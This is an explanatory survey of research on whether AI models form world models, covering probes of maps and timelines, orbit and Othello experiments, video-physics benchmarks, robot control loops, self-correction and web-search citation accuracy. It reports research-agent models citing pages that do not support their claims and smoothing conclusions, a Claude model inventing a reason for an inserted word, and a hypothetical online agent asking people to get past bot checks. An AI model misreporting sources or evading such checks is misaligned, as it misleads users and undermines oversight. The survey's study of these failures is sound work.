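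The scores are also easier to achieve than they look. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and always outputs that country's average location, has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama 2. Moving each of Llama 2's predictions to the average prediction for the correct country raises its score from 0.88 to 0.93 or more, even though this erases every difference between places in the same country. An R² of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence of a map, because sorting places accurately by country would also produce it.

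Word associations don't fully explain Llama's performance. Its typical error is less than a third of the article vectors' error. Its predictions also partly track position within countries, where predicted latitude has a correlation of 0.35 with true latitude, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz then removed everything in the activations that indicated the country and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55, and also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered it only to 0.46. I think this is the study's best evidence for something more like a map, since the original probe had apparently captured mostly differences between countries and missed some finer detail.

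A harder test counts against a single, uniform map. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, probes on both static word vectors and model activations did worse than guessing the average location of the missing places. With the Americas left out, the probe on Llama's activations was typically wrong by about 150 degrees of longitude. The models did better when the missing group was a historical period. Llama scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static word vectors scored below zero.

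Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. The largest model in the comparison had 7 billion weights, and richer word associations might or might not explain the remaining advantage. Static vectors have no bearing on causal evidence such as the Othello interventions, but they provide a baseline for future probing studies.

### Why word statistics contain maps and calendars

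Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where this geometry comes from. Let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of two words, and P_ij the frequency with which they occur near each other. The quantity

log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j))

is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would produce, and positive if they do so more often. Simple word-vector models in effect compress a table of these numbers for all pairs of words.

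Suppose that for the months of the year, the number depends only on how far apart two months are. January and March then have the same number as June and August, and each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematically, any table of this kind breaks down into waves. The longest waves go through one cycle per year. If x is a month's position, running from −1 to 1 over the year, these waves give the month the coordinates

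(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx),

which put the 12 months in order around a circle. Shorter waves add ripples. If the association between months fades exponentially with time, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. With σ = 1, which corresponds to half a year, the second wave is about half the size of the first, so the circle dominates. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to the predicted curves both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a language model.

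Places work similarly, but in two dimensions. If the names of nearby US states occur together more often than those of distant ones, the strongest components of the vectors change gradually across the country. A linear probe can combine a few of these components to recover latitude and longitude. Adding more makes the map more accurate, but slowly. In the theory, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

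The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the table. Other words had preserved the order, because "ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore it, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

This weakens the contrast between mere word statistics and the structure of the world. The statistics follow the yearly cycle because seasons affect what people do and write about. If most English-speaking skiers lived in Chile, "ski" would tend to appear near "August". The theory strictly applies only to simple word vectors, and language models can go further by using context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer.

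Even the final vectors that commercial models produce for whole texts contain information about when those texts were written. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vectors of a few texts at one end of a period from those of texts at the other end. Ranking US presidential speeches along this direction recovered much of their chronological order without a trained probe.

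### A map of Middle-earth

The same kind of statistics can produce a map of a place that doesn't exist. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) counted how often city names occurred together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. These counts predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. People who had read the texts and people who had memorised a map gave similar estimates of the cities' locations, but the counts predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's.

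In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones note that word-statistics models had already reconstructed maps from both news and novels, which they call surprising because such models have no perceptual contact with the places. The distances between cities in a news archive ultimately come from the Earth's surface, while those in Tolkien's books come from his imagination. A probe could recover either map, and its accuracy would not show which one describes a real place. Similarly, Ying and colleagues' truth probes accepted statements about Frodo that are correct within the fiction.

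### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A map describes how things are arranged, while a mechanism explains how they change. People can predict well without knowing the mechanism. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions very accurately but did not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity, the same force that makes objects fall and causes tides.

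In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would take the same step. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

They devised the inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others from only a few examples. Someone who understood Newton's laws would treat two planets alike if their systems were in the same state, meaning that the planets had the same mass, position and velocity relative to the sun. The method has five steps.

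1. Specify the state that the proposed world model uses.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and every answer was a linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their answers.
5. Measure how similar the answers to each pair of inputs are across all the copies, and compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

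If m_D(x) is the answer to input x from the copy trained on dataset D, the similarity of inputs x and x′ in the orbit experiment is

I(x, x′) = −(the average over all datasets D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²).

A similarity of zero means the answers always agree. For two orbits with nearly the same state, the oracle might answer 3.0 and 3.1 after training on one dataset, and −1.2 and −1.1 after training on another. The similarity is then −0.01. If the network's answers to the same two orbits differed by 2 each time, its similarity would be −4, which would show that it was not relying on the state. The method looks for a pattern in the functions the network learns. It doesn't mark individual answers as right or wrong, because 100 examples are compatible with many different functions.

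The orbit network did badly. It often gave different answers for orbits with similar states and similar answers for orbits with very different ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the force was proportional to

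cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)),

which does not depend on distance at all. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. When the same program was applied to predictions based on the true state, it found the correct law all five times.

A lack of information about mass does not seem to explain the network's failure to recover this law. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could learn little about that mass from the path. But Vafa and colleagues had included two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Masses are constant within a system, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too failed to recover the law.

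A smaller test covered three language models available in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but was not told that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor, and the formulas fitted to those estimates were wrong. The models had almost certainly encountered Newton's law in training, since physics textbooks state it, but they did not apply it here. They might have done so if told what the numbers meant. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

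### What the same probe found in Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello, using tasks that assigned each board a random yes-or-no answer. One score measured whether a network gave the same answer when different move lists led to the same board, and the other measured whether it gave different answers for different boards. Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. A transformer that had learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no such training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not made the network more likely to use the board in a new task.

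The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards when both allowed exactly the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed the same moves as the real board. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to perform the task they had been trained on.

This limits what the earlier interventions establish but does not contradict them. The interventions showed that the network used its record of the board to choose moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether it would use the board for something else. Their other results are more favourable. When they trained the transformer to predict which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had never learned Othello. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught it something useful about the board,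 although its scores on the inductive bias probe did not show this.

### Changing how the network learns

The failure with orbits may have come from how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, made three changes to a simpler version of the task, in which every planet orbits the same fixed sun.

The first concerned how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, about 140 of which span the Earth's orbit, and treated each interval as a separate word. Neighbouring intervals therefore started out as unrelated as any two words, and the network had to learn from data which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network with an R² of 0.86, but that a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.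 Because a network that cannot represent distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on it, they used the coordinates themselves as inputs.

With this change, small errors grew with each prediction until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found they worked less well. For their second change, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than intervals at every dataset size.

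Given 100 past positions, the network learned Kepler's approach rather than Newton's law, even though its predictions had improved. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9).

The third change was to let the network use only the two most recent positions. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions and Δt is the time between them, the next position is approximately

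r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a(r₁) · Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last bends it towards the sun. The acceleration, a, is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict r₂ accurately, a network with only these two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force. Accordingly, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

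Liu and colleagues therefore showed that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, and that its failure in the earlier experiment was not inevitable. But they chose two positions because they knew Newtonian mechanics needs exactly two, and a researcher studying an unknown system would not have that guidance. Their linear probes also show only that the force is present in the activations. Vafa and colleagues had set a harder test by asking whether the network would apply Newton's laws to a new task.

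### Good predictions and mechanisms

The network with 100 past positions, which learned ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately than the one that calculated forces. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out their errors, while a prediction from two points is sensitive to the error in each. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's approach of fitting ellipses here. A better score on the same kind of orbit doesn't show that a network is closer to learning the mechanism.

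The difference would matter if, for example, a collision suddenly changed a planet's speed. The network that fits ellipses would still be using positions from before the collision, so its predictions would be wrong until enough new positions had replaced them. The network that calculates forces should need only two positions after the collision to predict the planet's path correctly. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage in unfamiliar situations but describe it as speculation.

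As with Othello, a network that recovered the force law would have recovered the law written into the simulation, and only observations of real planets could show whether that law was right.

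## What cameras and bodies add

A camera gives a network observations that no writer has put into words first. If the water in a pan stops boiling, the next picture of the pan changes. Networks that learn from pictures or control robots therefore have a more direct connection to the world than text-only models. Whether this helps them separate true claims from false ones depends on what training rewards and on whether they can act and then observe the result.

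### How an image enters a network

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Most networks cut the grid into small squares called patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each containing 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. If xᵢ is the list of numbers for patch i, the network turns it into the vector

zᵢ = E · xᵢ + pᵢ,

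where E is a table of weights learned in training and pᵢ records where the patch was. The vectors then pass through an image encoder, usually a transformer, in which attention lets each patch draw on the others.

Developers connect the image encoder to a language model in two main ways. Some convert the encoder's outputs into vectors of the same length as the word vectors, so that the model processes images and words in one sequence. Others add new layers that let the model use the image while processing the text. Meta's announcement of its open *Llama 3.2* models (2024) describes the second method. While training the new layers and the encoder on pairs of images and text, Meta left the language model's weights unchanged.

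Models that take images as input are usually trained to predict the text that accompanies a picture. The pixels depend on the scene, but people wrote most of the text, so a model can still learn their mistakes, as it can from text alone.

A photograph also records only one event and does not by itself test a claim. It might show a thermometer reading 100°C in a pan of boiling water, but the network cannot move the thermometer, heat another pan or find out whether someone staged the picture. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about video. A model that only watches cannot observe the effects of its own actions, as a child playing with toys can, so it is very hard for the model to separate causes from correlations.

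### Whether pictures change how models handle words

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, tested whether training on pictures affects a model's answers to questions that contain only text. They compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, with the Llama 3.2 vision models that Meta built from them. The questions came from seven standard tests of science, common sense and reading. They measured how concrete each question was by averaging people's ratings of its words on a scale from abstract ("justice") to concrete ("apple").

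The smaller vision model scored 9.5 percentage points higher than its text-only counterpart, and the larger one scored 6.7 points higher. Their advantage was greatest on the most concrete questions. When asked to rate words for concreteness, the larger vision model also came somewhat closer to people's ratings than its text-only counterpart did.

The pictures probably did not cause these gains. To preserve the model's abilities with text, Meta left the language weights unchanged while training the new layers. Those layers have nothing to process when a prompt contains no image, so two models with the same language weights should answer nearly alike. Differences in post-training or in how the models responded to the test format might explain the gap. The concreteness scores are also crude. Names missing from the list of ratings received the maximum score, while words such as "the" could receive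 zero, so mentioning a person raised a question's score. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that common words might account for part of the pattern.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared 21 models with people by repeating a psychology experiment in which participants list whatever comes to mind when they read an abstract noun. For "art", someone might list a painting or a feeling of awe. Each model gave four answers for each of 293 nouns, ten times over. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues then calculated the correlation between a model's pattern across the nouns and people's, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

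The best model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.38 with people's answers, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. The human answers came from a study of German words, and the models received English translations, which might account for some of the gap. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

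The models did much better when a question named the sense or feeling. When asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch and emotion, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.87 between people. Text evidently contains much information about how words relate to the senses. The models can use this information when asked about it, but when they answer freely they do not use it as people do.

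Chlapanis and colleagues compared two Qwen3 models with their vision versions, and the text-only model in each pair matched people's ratings more closely. The table lists these results beside those for Llama.

| Models and test | Text-only version | Vision version |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama pair, questions answered correctly | 68.0% | 77.5% |
| Larger Llama pair, questions answered correctly | 78.8% | 85.5% |
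| Qwen3 4B, correlation with people's ratings | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B, correlation with people's ratings | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The Qwen3 pairs may differ in other parts of their training, so they do not show that pictures do harm. Post-training also seems to matter, since two base models followed people's free answers more closely than their post-trained versions did (0.41 against 0.37, and 0.45 against 0.36).

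Both studies measure how closely models resemble people, not how well they are connected to the world. A model could learn from novels to list "awe" for "art" without ever processing a painting, and a robot with excellent sensors might list associations that no person would.

### Physical law or familiar scenes

Video-generating models have to predict what happens next, so researchers can check their output against physics. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained such models on simulated moving and colliding shapes. The models predicted motion accurately under familiar conditions but failed under unfamiliar ones, where they seemed to copy the most similar training example. In choosing that example, they gave colour more weight than size, and size more than speed.

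Motamed and colleagues' Physics-IQ benchmark uses film of 66 real experiments, each carried out twice and shot from three angles. A model receives a description and the start of the scene, then generates the next five seconds. The score depends mostly on whether movement occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues corrected the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026). In their version, 100% means that the generated video resembles the first filming as closely as the second filming does. They found unclear instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59, and their corrections considerably changed the ranking of six models. The highest of 17 scores in a September 2026 comparison was 45.5%, for the model introduced in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026).

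Comparison with a film has a drawback, because a scene can often unfold in several ways that obey the same law. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by putting two objects in each scene and testing the relationship between them. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, whatever the frame rate or the distance to the camera. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that physics requires to be equal, the score is

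S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

Blocks that arrive after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds score 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. The six models tested averaged between 0.15 and 0.42 over eight kinds of motion, although all scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. For collisions, the score was the share of scenes in which the correct block travelled farther, and no model exceeded 0.08. Guessing the order would give about 0.5, so many of these videos probably failed in a more basic way, such as a block that hardly moved.

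Models that describe video were not much better at noticing violations of physical laws. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four of them correct videos and simulated ones that broke one of these laws. The best model judged about two thirds of the videos correctly, and the other three were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 40 tasks that include light, liquids, melting and magnetism. Software measures quantities such as angles and water levels in each video and compares them with the values predicted by physical laws. In a check of the software, animations that obeyed those laws scored an average of 97.5 out of 100. Among eight video models, Seedance 2.5 had the best overall score, 57.8, but scores varied widely between tasks.

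| Task | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Water settling in connected vessels | 96 | 99 |
| Ice floating in water | 76 | 86 |
| Free fall | 27 | 35 |
| Collision of equal masses | 15 | 26 |
| Melting ice that contains a stone | 3 | 15 |

Two tasks with melting ice help show whether a model applies a physical law or repeats a familiar outcome. In the first, plain floating ice melts and the water level should stay the same. Seedance scored 95.6 on this task. In the second, the ice contains a stone, and the level should fall because the sunken stone displaces less water than it did while the ice held it up. All eight models scored zero for physics on this task and earned their few points for keeping the scene visually consistent. A model that always left the level unchanged would pass the first task and fail the second. The scores don't prove that Seedance did this, but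 as with the simulated orbits, success in a familiar case does not establish that a model follows the law.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether motion in generated videos changes when the physical conditions do. They asked ten models to generate scenes with stated values of gravity, friction and speed. To find the gravity in a video, they replayed the scene in a simulator at many settings and chose the one whose motion matched best. They had to hold friction fixed because an object sliding on a level surface slows at the rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity, so the motion alone determines only their product.

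The gravity in the videos barely followed the instructions, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct simulated videos. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest gravity errors of the models, but objects in one of its Moon scenes moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s². The Moon's gravity is about 1.6 m/s², and the Earth's is 9.8. In another test, a fast book should knock a can onto a shelf and a slow one should not. The best model got both outcomes right in at most 42% of the pairs that could be judged, even though the prompts described the expected outcome.

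These models may also lack practice linking numbers in a prompt to motion. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on simulated videos with known settings, its errors fell, even for kinds of interaction it had not trained on. Video models can therefore learn to respond better to physical conditions. But the November 2026 results for existing models fit better with copying familiar scenes than with applying a law.

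### The loop in a robot

Unlike a video model, a robot can act on an object and receive a picture of the result. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. One well-documented example is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024. It adds a smaller network for actions to a model already trained on images and text. The combined model was trained to reproduce the movements of robots that people operated by remote control. In use, it runs in a loop, taking in new images and producing the next movements.

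1. The network receives the current camera images, the angles of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of 50 future movements.
3. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence.
4. The cameras and joint sensors supply new readings, and the network plans again.

If the gripper closes beside the cup, the next image shows the cup still on the table, so the network can try again. Like the thermometer reading, this image is a test, because it would have been different if the robot had grasped the cup. But on robots that made 50 movements a second, π0 took in new images only after every 25 movements, so it could not respond to a slip during the half second between them.

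The network does not necessarily register the event as a mistake. π0 outputs movements but does not predict what the cameras will show, so it has nothing to compare the new image with. It responds to the new scene, with the cup on the table. Gao and colleagues mention a newer group, called world action models, that also predict future states. Such a system could compare its prediction with the next image, but this would help only if its developers used the difference to guide the robot or train the network.

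Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, follows a similar loop but splits it between a large model on remote servers, which processes the images, and a smaller component on the robot, which turns the results into about 50 commands a second. In a later version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, the model writes out its reasoning between movements, and a second model plans the task and estimates progress. That estimate is a more explicit check, but it comes from another neural network, which may misinterpret the image.

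In ordinary use, a failed grasp changes the network's activations and the robot's next action but not the weights, so the network keeps no lasting record of the failure. The weights change only if developers save the attempt and train on it. Physical Intelligence did this for a later model, π*0.6, using robots' own attempts and people's corrections.

Robots that learn by imitation have particular trouble outside their training conditions. A small error puts the robot in a position its teachers never reached, where it is likelier to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how badly this can accumulate. If the network errs with probability ε at each step in situations from its training, the expected number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to

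ε · T², instead of ε · T.

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the first formula gives 10 errors and the second gives 0.1. Fresh images help only if training included recoveries from similar mistakes.

Modest changes can also make a seemingly reliable model fail. In LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 set of simulated tests, models' success rates fell from about 95% on the original tasks to below 30% after changes to the camera position or the robot's starting pose. Training in more varied settings helps. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in. With data from about 100 locations, it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes.

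A robot that acts and senses the results can check only what its sensors can reach. It may find out that a cup in the sink is empty, but it can't find out there when Elizabeth I died or whether dogs see blue.

### Separating perception from imagination

A person can picture a cup on an empty table and usually still know that the table is empty. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the process that separates perception from imagination, and also for telling memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. It can fail in healthy people. In 1910, Cheves Perky asked participants to imagine objects, such as a banana, on a screen while she secretly projected faint pictures of those objects onto it. Most participants thought they had imagined the pictures.

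Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming studied the opposite mistake in 2023. More than 600 people looked for faint striped patterns in visual noise while imagining stripes. If people discounted the part of an image that they knew they had imagined, picturing the same pattern should have made them less likely to report a real one. It made them more likely to. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain combines the two signals and compares the total with a threshold. If s is the strength of the signal from the eyes and m the strength of the imagined one, a person judges the pattern real when

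s + m > c,

where c is the threshold. The method usually works because imagined signals tend to be weak, but vivid imagination can cross the threshold alone.

In 2025, Dijkstra and colleagues repeated the task with 26 people in a brain scanner. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, varied with the combined strength of the signals and predicted whether someone would judge a pattern real, even when they were wrong. Activity in the anterior insula, farther forward, was associated with the yes-or-no decision. These scans don't establish that the activity causes the judgment.

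Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when another mechanism in the brain classifies it as a reliable signal of the present world. The theory is disputed, but the experiments on stripes do not depend on it.

No known part of a standard vision-language or robot model detects whether an input came from the physical world. Images enter through an encoder, joint angles have their own place in the input, and special markers separate the user's words from the model's. An image takes the same route whether it comes from a live camera or a generated video, and if the pixels are identical, the network computes identical activations. Developers can train a network to detect the small flaws that many generated images contain, but it may miss generated images that lack them.

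Some models can partly distinguish what they produced from what someone else supplied. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted an unrelated word into a Claude model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added activations for that word to the model's earlier processing, its answers more often described the word as intended and gave an invented reason for it. The model evidently used a trace of its earlier processing, though the ability was unreliable. This ability resembles reality monitoring more closely than a separate input route does, but it concerns who wrote the words.

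### Grounding without a body

In January 2026, Ma and Narayanan argued in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a system can get the feedback it needs without a body. They define grounding as symbols getting consistent meanings from things outside the symbols themselves, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They define intelligence as having four abilities and ask what each requires.

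- Prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from its statistics.
- Motivation needs grounding, because something outside the symbols has to make one state better than another.
- An understanding of causes needs interaction with an environment that follows consistent rules, but the environment may be digital.
- Learning from experience needs feedback about which results are good, and programs that mastered chess and Go obtained it without bodies.

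They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. Their example is a language model on a server that has to earn a set amount of money online. It can write code, offer services, and ask a person to make payments or get past bot checks. Although it has no body, it can test its ideas against the world by finding out which services sell.

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require a body. They accept that physical intuition may require one, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. Much of this conclusion follows from their definitions, so someone who counts skill with physical objects as part of intelligence can reject the argument at the start. Ma and Narayanan also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a sufficiently rich digital environment is hard to build.

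The kind of environment a network interacts with matters more than a body for tying its outputs to physical reality. A chess program gets consistent feedback, but that feedback comes from the rules of chess and would be the same if water boiled at 50°C. The online trader gets feedback from real customers, which shows whether they will pay for a recipe but not directly whether its oven temperature is right. A model on a distant server that can read a thermometer in an oven has no body either, yet its answer about that oven can depend on the actual temperature.

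## Checking an answer with searches, programs, proofs and measurements

A language model computes the probabilities for the next token using only its weights and its input. Unless something else reads an oven's thermometer and adds the temperature to the prompt, those probabilities are the same whether the oven is hot or cold.

Developers get around this with a program that runs alongside the network.

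1. The network writes a request in an agreed format, such as a line asking for the temperature of oven 3.
2. The program recognises the request, pauses the network and reads the thermometer.
3. The program adds the reading to the text so far.
4. The network continues from the longer text, so the reading can affect the answer.

The same loop can connect a model to a search engine, a programming language or a laboratory. In each case the result comes back as part of the network's input.

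### Reviewing an answer without new information

A simpler method, called intrinsic self-correction, is to ask the model to reconsider its own answer without outside evidence. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* with 29 open models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, school arithmetic, and questions about whether a correlation implies a cause. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 that involved passages.

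Reviewing an answer can correct a mistake or spoil a right answer. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − A) · r − A · h,

which is positive only if A is less than r/(r + h). On the passages, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35%) and spoiled 159 of its 2,921 right ones (5.4%). At those rates, a review helps only a model whose first answers are less than about 87% accurate. This model started at 89%, so it lost 1.1 percentage points. The more accurate a model already is, the less often it can afford to spoil a right answer.

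The wording of the review instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to review their answers about the passages, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while instructions that pushed harder for a change led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Self-correction works much better when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, included a logic problem known as SAT. A formula such as

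(x or not y or z) and (not x or y or z)

has to come out true, and the task is to find values for the variables that make it so. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only means confirming that each pair of brackets contains at least one true item. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the review.

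| Model | SAT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (SAT), 2.5 Pro (exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% and made 9.3% wrong, so most of the changes cancelled out. Reviewing a SAT solution can count as verification in the mathematical sense, because the result depends on whether the values satisfy the formula. When a model reviews its answer about someone's date of birth, it can rely only on its weights, which also produced the first answer.

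Many newer models reason at length before answering, and they often reconsider an answer they have already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in eight such models solving mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reconsiderations left the answer unchanged, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

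Models sometimes miss an error because it appears in their own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistakes, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, in either the user's message or the model's unfinished reply. Across 14 models not trained for long reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap, so the models could already correct many of these errors. But planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. When Tsui took errors the models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

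### Four kinds of external check

Some errors require information from outside the network. The table lists four ways to get it.

| Check | What goes out | What comes back | Sign of an error | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | A query | Pages or extracts | A page contradicts the claim, or none supports it | A mistake the pages share |
| Running a program | Code and test inputs | Outputs or an error message | A wrong output or a crash | Inputs nobody tried |
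| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Acceptance, or the step that failed | A rejected step | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Instrument | An instruction to measure | A reading | A reading that differs from the prediction | A faulty instrument or a misread result |

### Search and citation

A search can supply facts that are too recent or obscure to be in the model's weights, and citations let a reader see where a claim came from. But the pages it finds are testimony, like the training data, and the model may misreport them.

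In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that could search the web on 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, but a reader who clicked a link and skimmed the page would usually have found nothing wrong.

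More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts from different pages as the material accumulated.

The method may make the models look worse than they were. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a page could fail for not supporting a sentence that the citation was never intended to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions two other tests with different results. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on one, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality on the other.

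A report can also cite a relevant page for each statement and still draw too strong a conclusion. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report which concluded that generating images by predicting them piece by piece looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion. One paper the report cited found that people preferred images from Emu3, a system that uses the piece-by-piece approach, to those from a Stable Diffusion model. But a table in the same paper showed that Emu3 scored lower on an automated test, and the report's conclusion did not reflect this.

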